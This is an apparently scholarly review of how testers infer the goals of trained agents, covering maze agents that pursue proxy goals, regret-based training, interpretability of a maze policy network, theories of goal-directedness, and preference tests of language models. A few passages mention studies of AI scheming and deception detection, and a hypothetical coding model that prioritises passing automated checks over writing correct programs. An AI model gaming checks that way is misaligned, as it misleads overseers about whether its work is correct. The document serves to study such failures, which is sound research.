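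For agents, environment variants take the place of groups, and there are too many to list. A 13-by-13 maze where each cell can be wall or open has more than 10⁵⁰ layouts, even before counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Return takes the place of accuracy, but it is not comparable across variants. A return of 0.3 may be poor in one maze and the best possible in another, whereas an accuracy of 30% is poor in any group of birds.

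### Lowest return and highest regret

Suppose a tester has measured an agent in two variants:

| Variant | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, these could be mazes in which the cheese is 23 steps away (B) and 2 steps away (C). In B, the mouse goes straight to the cheese. In C, it visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on its 12th step. A search for the highest regret picks C, but a search for the lowest return picks B, even though the mouse makes no mistake there.

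Regret is the best return obtainable in a variant minus the return the agent obtained there. For a policy π in a variant θ,

regret(π, θ) = max V_I(π′, θ) − V_I(π, θ)

where V_I is the expected return under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Regret still gives some variants more weight than others. A mouse that ignored the cheese would have a regret of 0.9 in C but only 0.1 in B, so the search favours variants where the agent can lose a lot of return. The discount factor also affects what counts as a serious failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set it to 0.999 in their mazes. A mouse that reaches the cheese 50 steps late then loses only about 5% of its return, so regret mostly measures whether the mouse gets the cheese at all.

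### Training against the worst variant

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to train agents as well as to describe their failures. The standard training objective is the highest average return over a fixed mix of variants. Minimax expected regret instead asks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst case:

min over π of max over Λ of regret(π, Λ)

Here Λ is any mix of variants, and regret(π, Λ) is the average regret over that mix. This is like a game in which an adversary chooses the mix after seeing the policy. The adversary can always achieve the highest regret with a single variant, because an average is never higher than its largest term.

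Their two theorems compare these objectives when distinguishing variants are rare in training and common in deployment. In a distinguishing variant, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can lose more than C as measured by the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing variants in training and β their share in deployment, with all other variants non-distinguishing. Training is imperfect, so it may stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best possible score.

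The first theorem concerns average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that training may stop at, that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and for which

V_I(π, deployment) < max V_I(π′, deployment) − βC

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing variants and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the variants. If α is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy is good enough to pass, but not how likely training is to find it.

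The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret. Any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret satisfies

V_I(π, deployment) ≥ max V_I(π′, deployment) − ε

for every deployment mix of variants that the adversary could have chosen. In this model the agent sees the whole variant, so some policy acts optimally in all of them and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that one has a regret of at most ε in every variant, and therefore in every mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix must meet the minimax condition.

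The second proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the guarantee holds even if nobody has thought of the proxy. But the same ε is a much stricter requirement here, because it limits the loss in every variant instead of the average loss. The guarantee also depends on how well the adversary finds the worst variant. If its choice is always within δ of the worst, the loss in deployment can be as high as ε + δ.

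The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. Its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two variants, whichever door it tends to choose. An adversary that looks only for the highest regret will keep presenting the doors, so training won't push the mouse's regret below 0.5 elsewhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that learning does stagnate in this way and proposes a refined objective under which it continues.

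### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze. In the first, the proxy goal was the top left corner, where the cheese usually lay. In the second, the proxy goal was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, and the run ended when the agent reached either one. The agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, to encourage the agent to pursue the dish. The third was their version of keys and chests.

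They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with mixes of none and all for comparison, and compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws every maze at random from the mix.
- Prioritised level replay also draws mazes from the mix, but keeps a store of the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
- ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, no edit could move the cheese out of the corner or off the dish.

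They estimated regret in two ways. One calculated the best possible return exactly, and the other used the highest return the agent had obtained in that maze during training.

With domain randomisation, agents in the corner mazes pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing mazes made up at least about 10% of the mix, the same threshold as in keys and chests. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner mazes at 1%, and some did at even smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret trained agents to pursue the intended goal in all three environments, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

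The regret-based methods worked because they trained the agent on distinguishing mazes far more often than those mazes appeared in the underlying mix. Training longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute. In the dish mazes, domain randomisation improved slowly when 1 in 1,000 mazes was a distinguishing one. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level most regret-based methods had reached within 200 million.

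All three methods failed when the mix contained no distinguishing mazes, because there were none to find. ACCEL overcame this when its edits could also put the cheese in a random place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and found some where agents that did well overall still failed.

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best possible return from past runs. An agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a maze with many keys and few chests, so the estimate was too low and the maze seemed to involve little regret. Because ACCEL can generate more mazes from those that score highly, it filled its store with the wrong ones.

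### Why training against the lowest return fails

An adversary that looks for the lowest return has the advantage of not needing an estimate of the best possible return. But if B and C were the only variants, a policy that got 0.1 in both would count as perfect, because no policy can do better in B, even though it could have got 0.9 in C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained this way may do no better in any variant than the best return possible in the adversary's worst variants, and so may still pursue a proxy goal.

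In practice, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the corner mazes the adversary stored, for most training mixes. This was true of only about 18% of randomly drawn mazes with the cheese in the corner. An agent can't learn from a maze where it can never earn a reward, and the agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in an unsolvable maze, where every policy does equally badly. Regret is also better for testing a finished agent, because searching for the lowest return would mostly find mazes that no agent could solve.

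### Estimating the best possible return

Computing regret requires knowing the best possible return, which can be hard to find. In the corner mazes, a shortest-path algorithm gives it exactly. In keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every maze. Larger environments may allow no exact method.

Regret can also be estimated by comparing the agent with a second agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced regret-based training of this kind. It estimates regret as the second agent's best return in a variant minus the first agent's average return. This underestimates regret if both agents have learned the same proxy goal, because the second agent will miss the cheese too. Training a new agent from scratch on each variant avoids this problem, but *Solving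 Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires a lot of computation when learning takes many steps.

Most practical methods instead estimate regret from the agent's best past return, its value estimates, or both. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common formulas for this in a simulator for robot navigation. The scores tracked how often the agent succeeded, not its regret, so training kept returning to variants the agent had already mastered. Training worked well when the team used only solvable variants and scored them by the agent's true failure rate, so the problem seems to be the estimates, not regret as an objective.

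Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a better formula for estimating regret, which measures opportunities that the agent reached but then missed. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a run, but halfway through it reaches a position from which it could expect a total of 0.7, counted from the start. The best policy would get at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.4. This reasoning requires a deterministic environment and correct value estimates. Estimates that are too high can make unsolvable mazes look promising, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any maze that the agent has never solved.

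That rule makes sense in training but could ruin a test of goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese in a distant dead end, so the search would discard such mazes, even though they give the clearest evidence of a wrong goal. Estimating regret from the best past return has the same problem. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, its best return there is zero, and so is the estimated regret.

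Value estimates can also be misleading, because they may reflect the proxy goal, as the CoinRun agent's did. Regret calculated from those estimates would mostly measure missed chances to reach the end of the level, and could be low for an agent that ignored every coin. A tester should therefore estimate the best achievable return using something that does not share the agent's training history, such as a planning algorithm or an agent trained only on that variant.

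### What the search can miss

A search can only find variants that its generator produces. If 1 variant in 100,000 exposes the wrong goal, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. In an example from Mead and colleagues, random mazes contain a key and a locked door, but the mouse needs the key in only a small fraction of them because it can usually walk around the door. They found that methods based on random generation fail as mazes get larger. Their own generator learns to build each maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view, which makes it easier to identify the parts that caused trouble.

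If a generator always puts the cheese in the corner, no search method can find a maze with the cheese elsewhere among those it generates. Finding no high regret in the generated mazes therefore provides no evidence about the agent's regret when the cheese is elsewhere.

### Testing the worst variant again

The variant with the highest measured regret usually looks worse than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes it for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the most successful. The winning version scores high partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck does not carry over. A search for the worst variant similarly favors variants where the agent was unlucky. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) mentions the corresponding danger in training, where a search may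 concentrate on tasks where the agent did badly only by chance.

The effect can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in every one of 10,000 variants, and the tester makes ten runs in each. There is a 77% chance that the agent will fail six or more times in at least one variant. In the 100 variants with the worst results, its average measured success rate will be about 58%, although it is no worse at them than at any others.

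The remedy is to choose the worst variants with one set of runs and measure them with another. Rutherford and colleagues do this when they evaluate trained agents. They draw 10,000 random solvable variants, make ten runs in each, keep a chosen percentage with the lowest success rates, then run the agent again on those. They report only the second set of results. In the example, ten fresh runs in each of the 100 variants would bring the measured success rate back to about 90%, with a standard error of about 1 point.

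*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is greatest when many candidates are nearly tied, as in the example. If the agent fails all ten runs in one variant and almost never fails elsewhere, the first estimate needs little correction. Berman and colleagues compared several statistical corrections and found none that was best for every purpose. A tester with a simulator can easily re-estimate the failure rate from fresh runs, so they usually don't need to choose a correction.

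Fresh runs measure how bad the selected variants are, but the first round may have missed a worse one. Suppose one of the 10,000 variants has a true success rate of only 60%. It has a 38% chance of failing fewer than four of its first ten runs, which would keep it out of the worst 100. More runs per variant in the first round reduce this risk. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, the tester can change an irrelevant detail, such as a wall far from every route, instead of repeating the run, and see whether the failure persists.

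### From finding a failure to identifying the goal

High regret that persists in fresh runs shows that the agent performs badly on the intended goal, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may be pursuing the corner, following a rule such as "go up and right", or unable to find its way, and any of these could produce a regret of 0.9 in the same maze.

To identify the goal, the tester should search for variants in which the candidates predict the most different behaviour. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this by choosing the environment in which no single policy does well by all the candidate goals:

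max over θ of min over π of Σ P(g) × regret_g(π, θ)

Here P(g) is the current probability of candidate goal g, regret_g is the regret measured by that goal, and the sum is over all candidates. After each demonstration, the method updates the probabilities and chooses the next environment. In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three target squares and avoids squares of lava. One fixed maze would reveal only the nearest target. Three mazes chosen this way revealed all the targets and most of the lava.

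The five-cell corridor shows how the formula works. The agent starts in the middle, and the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are equally probable.

| Coin in cell | Steps in the run | Average regret of the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.45 |

With the coin in cell 1 and ten steps, an agent can visit one end and then the other, so the best compromise loses little. With five steps, it can reach only one end. A tester who follows the formula will therefore shorten the run as well as move the coin.

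The formula also gives zero to the coin in cell 4, although an agent that stopped there would show that it was not trying to reach the right end. It counts only differences that force a loss of reward, which suits its original purpose of learning a reward function that works well everywhere. A tester who only wants to know the goal can compare predicted behaviour directly, by simulating an agent for each candidate goal and looking for variants where one run would usually tell them apart.

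Such a variant need not involve any regret. For example, a maze with a forced detour on the way to the corner separates a mouse that wants the corner from one that only goes up and right. If the cheese is in the corner, the first mouse gets it with no regret, so a search for that mouse's worst failure would never select this maze.

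## Deciding whether a single goal describes the agent

Asking which goal an agent pursues assumes that it has one goal and keeps it in every variant. But an agent might fetch cheese in some mazes and head for the corner in others, or follow a rule that involves no goal.

### One network, two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, though not always in the corner. Mini's team ran the agent in 10,000 new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that block and the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In the rest, it went to the top right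 or reached neither.

The team then tried to predict from the maze alone whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and tested it on mazes left out of the fitting. The three features were the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was short.

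Mini's team conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. But an agent with a single fixed goal can also go to different places in different mazes. Suppose an agent's reward function is the same in every maze, with 1 for the cheese and 1.5 for the corner. The run ends when it reaches either, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent will choose the cheese whenever the cheese is at least 8 steps nearer than the corner, and the corner otherwise.

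The data give some evidence against such a trade-off. An agent that weighed the two trips would consider how many steps away the corner was, but that number alone predicted the agent's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". Such an agent would also ignore straight-line distances, since it has to walk around the walls. But the most useful of the three features was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and leaving it out cut the accuracy to 75.9%. Perhaps the agent responds to cheese mainly when it is close to where cheese used to be. There is weaker evidence that the agent also responds to cheese that is close to the fork in a straight line, even if the walk is long. Leaving out that feature lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in several similar networks the feature had no effect or the opposite effect.

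The regression still gets 17.6% of the mazes wrong. The agent may choose partly at random, or its choice may depend on something nobody measured. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated runs in the same maze, not just one. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) reports a similar difficulty in a simple environment, where agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The paper explores the possibility that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, as an explicit instruction would.

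### Looking for the goal inside the network

The maze network has a layer with 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Each grid corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found eleven channels in which high values marked the location of the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the values in all eleven with those from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they carry some other information too.

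The difference was smaller on a broader measure. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. An average over all squares may understate the channels' role, because at many squares the agent would take the same step wherever the cheese was.

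The team could also steer the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

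These experiments show that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its route, which is closer to a belief than to a goal. In another experiment, the team measured the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit, based on a maze with a path to the extreme top right, drew the agent towards that corner, but reversing the edit did not drive it away. None of these experiments identifies a part of the network that decides between the two destinations.

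### Three views of what a goal is

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues illustrate it with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola, so physics predicts its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room at this temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its network's weights, even if the program only reacts to the current position without planning ahead.

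*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies systems that behave as if they were agents, whether or not they lack some further property that real agency might require. Some philosophers deny that thermostats are really agents, and the paper sets that dispute aside.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. For an agent that takes a series of actions, their measure is

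MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here U is the candidate goal, written as a reward function, and π is the agent's actual policy. The policy π_β predicts how an imperfect agent pursuing U would behave. When β is 0, that imperfect agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. There are n available actions, so log(1/n) is the score for guessing at random. The sum is over the steps of a run, and E_π is the average over the agent's runs. The measure is therefore how much better U predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does when β is set to its best-fitting value.

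In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β also predicts 80%, so the score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Because β is fitted, doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score. This fixes a problem with the earlier likelihoods for the corridor, which depended on how much the coin was worth.

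The score measures evidence of a goal rather than how strongly the agent is attached to it. When MacDermott's team made a target region larger, agents that reached it optimally got lower scores, because the region was now easier to reach by luck. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. If an agent can affect an end only through some means, its score for the means is at least as high as its score for the end, so a high score for keys doesn't show that the agent values keys for their own sake.

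The main difficulty for the predictive view is that two systems can behave alike in every test and still differ in a way that matters later. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well whenever that serves its purpose. Someone who follows Dennett can reply that such a difference matters only because it would eventually appear in behaviour, so good enough tests would reveal it. That is fair in principle, but a tester may be unable to create the situation that reveals the difference. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first step and so spend their runs in different places. They suggest that studying a network's internal mechanisms could help, though they considered behavioural methods more practical at the time.

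A second view is that a goal is a structure inside the system that causes its behaviour, and that researchers can find it. Mini and colleagues took this approach, as did Arghal and colleagues in the second half of their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated text mazes. Arghal's team trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. It identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its target near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal steps were optimal on this decoded map. The team take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a weak pursuit of the target.

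That figure needs a baseline. Open mazes usually offer more than one optimal step, so a slightly wrong map will make many wrong steps look right there, and the share was highest (88.4%) in the most open mazes for which the team reports it. Overall, the decoded map accounted for the model's steps less well than the real maze did (82.5% against about 87%). Editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the team edited every layer at once, at certain places in the text, so they leave open whether the model uses the decoded information.

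*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises two deeper objections to this approach. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, can produce the same goal-directed behaviour in different ways, so there may be no common structure to find. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

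They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a universal code for goals that anyone could read directly from the weights, but much weaker evidence against finding a goal in one particular network. Mini's team needed only the code their own network used, and they checked it by changing the activations and observing what the agent did. The point about yellow things is harder to answer, because studying the network's insides cannot show what the yellow things in its environment are.

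Rajcic and Søgaard hold a third view, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score like MEG describes how well a chosen model fits a system, and another model may fit equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents even in principle.

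Their best argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. One can always add another condition, and no list of goals will settle them all. Some of their other examples are less convincing. They say that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random would be indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. But as they concede in a footnote, MEG gives every policy a score of zero there, which just means that such a maze contains no evidence either way.

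The reply to the argument about fine detail is that a measurement can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Testers who agree on the candidate goals, the variants and how to score predictions should all get the same result. They can also test any distinction that matters to them. For example, to find out whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things, they can offer it white cheese and a yellow block. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so in practice the disagreement is mostly about what researchers can justifiably conclude from a score.

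That question is more pressing for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because we know that dogs want food. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) accepts that it may be reasonable to describe models as having beliefs and goals, but criticises many studies of AI scheming for doing so when their findings do not support it.

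### Comparing four descriptions

A tester doesn't have to settle the philosophical question to find out which description of an agent predicts its behaviour best. There are four kinds to compare:

- One fixed goal, which may include a trade-off between two objects, plus some rate of error.
- A goal that depends on context, such as "cheese if it lies near the corner, otherwise the corner".
- A mixture, in which the agent picks a goal at random with fixed probabilities at the start of each run.
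- A goal-free rule, like the "devices" of Orseau and colleagues, which react to their surroundings without planning a route.

The tester fits each description to one set of variants and uses it to predict the agent's behaviour in others. Suppose the cheese and the corner are always equally far from the fork, so a fixed trade-off would favour the same one every time. Suppose also that in half the mazes, where the cheese is near the corner, the agent goes to the cheese in 90% of runs, to the corner in 8% and to neither in 2%. In the other half, it goes to the cheese in 20% of runs, to the corner in 78% and to neither in 2%. Finally, suppose that a goal-free rule, "at every fork, take the branch that points most nearly up and right", leads to the agent's actual destination in 60% of runs.

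| Description | Fitted numbers | Correct predictions | Typical probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (cheese), with errors | 1 | 55% | 0.37 |
| Goal-free rule, with errors | 1 | 60% | 0.39 |
| Mixture of cheese and corner | 2 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Goal depends on where the cheese is | 4 | 84% | 0.62 |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a description assigned to the actual outcomes. Guessing evenly among the three outcomes would score 0.33. The share of correct predictions cannot distinguish a fixed goal from a mixture of goals, because both descriptions always rate cheese the most likely outcome. The 71.4% for always guessing "cheese" in Mini's mazes therefore fits both. The last column does distinguish them, because their predictions differ when the agent misses the cheese. An agent that wants only cheese and makes mistakes should end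 up in various places, while one with a mixture of goals should go to the corner.

The tester should report the simplest description that predicts about as well as the best one. The number of mazes needed depends on how much the descriptions differ in predictive accuracy. In the example, with one run per maze, the context-dependent goal predicts better than the mixture by about two standard errors after 20 held-out mazes and by more than six after 200.

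To judge whether the best description is good enough, the tester can run the agent several times in each maze. If its choices vary within a maze as much as the description predicts, the description leaves little unexplained. If the agent always does the same thing in the same maze, the description is missing some feature that determines the choice. That feature may not be visible in the maze. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, simulated an agent that became more likely to give up on its target each time it ran into a barrier. A tester who recorded only the layout might think this agent gave up at random.

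The held-out variants should also differ in kind from the ones used for fitting. If all the mazes come from the same generator, a description can predict behaviour accurately by capturing habits that only work in such mazes. A tester could fit the descriptions on small mazes and use them to predict behaviour in large ones, or hold out every maze with the cheese at the bottom left.

### How many goals does a mouse have?

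Sheng and colleagues made part of this comparison with real mice. The data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The team fitted models with one to six goals, each with its own reward function, and used a small neural network to estimate which goal was active at each step. Their held-out scores, converted to typical probabilities, were:

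| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical probability of the mouse's next move | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

An even guess among the four possible moves would score 0.25. The team chose three goals, identified as finding water, going home and exploring, and said that the improvement levels off from four, though the scores keep rising. Scores for a robot arm operated by people also rose up to six goals, but the extra "goals" beyond four lasted too briefly to interpret. Dividing one activity into smaller pieces can therefore improve the score, so the score alone doesn't determine how many goals there are.

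The held-out scores may also favor the models with several goals. The neural network's estimate of the goal at each step is based partly on the mouse's move at that step. If the scores use those estimates, the models with several goals predict each move using information about the move itself, which the single-goal model doesn't have. The fitted goals are better evidence that the mouse has several goals. One leads to the water and another to the entrance, and changes between them tend to coincide with visits to those places. "Exploring" has no particular destination, so it may just collect whatever the other two do not explain.

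All the runs came from the same labyrinth, and the comparison did not include a rule that made no reference to goals. A table of each mouse's usual turns might have predicted its moves just as well. To distinguish habits from goals, the experimenters could block a familiar corridor or move the water.

### What would count against any goal

A blocked corridor is a good test for trained agents too, once the tester has checked that they can take detours. If an agent keeps pushing against the wall, or keeps moving up and right wherever that now leads, the goal-free rule predicts its behaviour better than a goal does.

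A list of contexts that keeps growing also counts against a goal. A context-dependent description can fit any behavior if every maze counts as a new context, but then it only records what the agent did. Suppose two contexts are enough for 100 mazes, but 1,000 mazes require twenty and each new kind of maze requires more. The tester then can't use the supposed goals to predict what the agent will do, and should drop them.

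If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choices would count against a single fixed ranking, although the agents that Brown and Young tested mostly chose consistently. A goal that depends on which objects are present might still fit such circular choices. On Dennett's view, an agent can have a goal even if testers find no planning inside its network, as the Go program shows, though finding none would rule out a goal on a view that requires an internal structure. Parts of a network can also favour different things, as the CoinRun agent's policy and value estimate did, and the tester should then say which part the description covers.

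The best-supported account of the maze network so far is that its goal depends on context, but Mini and colleagues did not compare this account with a goal-free rule. The obvious one is "go up and right, but turn towards cheese that looks close". Results from one pair of their mazes count against this rule. The straight-line distances were the same in both mazes, but the walls made the route to the cheese much longer in one, and the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. A rule that responded only to how close the cheese looked would have treated the two mazes alike.

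## Language-model agents: from single prompts to tasks of many steps

Testers have to infer a maze agent's goal from its movements, but they can ask a language model a question, have it choose between two described outcomes, have it take the next step in a half-finished task, or have it carry out a whole task with tools such as a web browser. The first three tests take less work to run, so testers would like to use them to predict what the model does in long tasks, but several studies from 2026 found that such predictions often fail.

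### Four tests of one model

Suppose a tester suspects that a coding model prioritizes passing the automated checks on its programs over writing correct programs. The tester could ask the model which it prioritizes. They could offer it a choice between a correct program that fails a faulty check and a wrong program that passes every check. They could show it the record of a repair job in which one check still fails, and see what it does next. Or they could give it a broken program and let it work until it finishes.

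The table shows how far each test meets the four conditions of a shortcut test on a classifier.

| Test | Tester sets the whole input | Each goal calls for one response | Trials are independent | Response is not a means to something else | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | yes | if the question is well designed | yes | usually | what the model says |
| Forced choice between outcomes | yes | yes | yes | not always | how it ranks described outcomes |
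| Next action after a fixed transcript | yes | sometimes | yes | no | how one fact changes one action |
| Full task with tools | only the starting point | rarely | between runs, not between steps | no | what it does, and how often |

Trials are independent only if each one starts a new conversation. Runs of a full task also need fresh files and an empty memory.

### Forced choices between outcomes

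In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always replied "A" would look indifferent.

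To turn the choices into a scale, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The choices were very consistent. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model answering at random. The larger the model, the better the utilities predicted its choices.

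In one disturbing result, this method implied that GPT-4o, now an old model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This exchange rate comes from fitting the utility of N lives as a ln N + b for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A model that barely distinguishes ten lives from a hundred has a small a, so even slight favouritism produces a huge exchange rate. The exchange rate may therefore reflect the model's insensitivity to numbers as much as its bias.

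A high rank also doesn't show that the model values an outcome for its own sake. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 small scenarios in which starting states led to good or bad final states with different probabilities. The larger models ranked the starting states roughly by how good their likely final states were, so an outcome can rank high because of what it is likely to lead to.

### Whether the choices predict behaviour

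Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but this still tests only what a model says it would do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift in research towards observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that many of these choices are also hypothetical. For example, a model told that it controls a runaway trolley has little reason to believe the scenario is real.

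Wang and colleagues therefore required 20 models to do the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Preferences were more similar across models for kinds of question (a typical correlation of 0.79) than for kinds of professional work (0.5 to 0.6). This is a better test because the choice has a consequence. Still, having to do the work deters only a model that minds doing it, and the model makes the choice and does the work in the same response.

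Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether a model's ranking carries over to separate conversations. They had five models rank 72 entities to which people might donate. When a user later asked where to donate, the models' advice closely followed their rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences. However, asking where to donate is nearly the same as asking for the ranking, and the prompt called the decision subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences.

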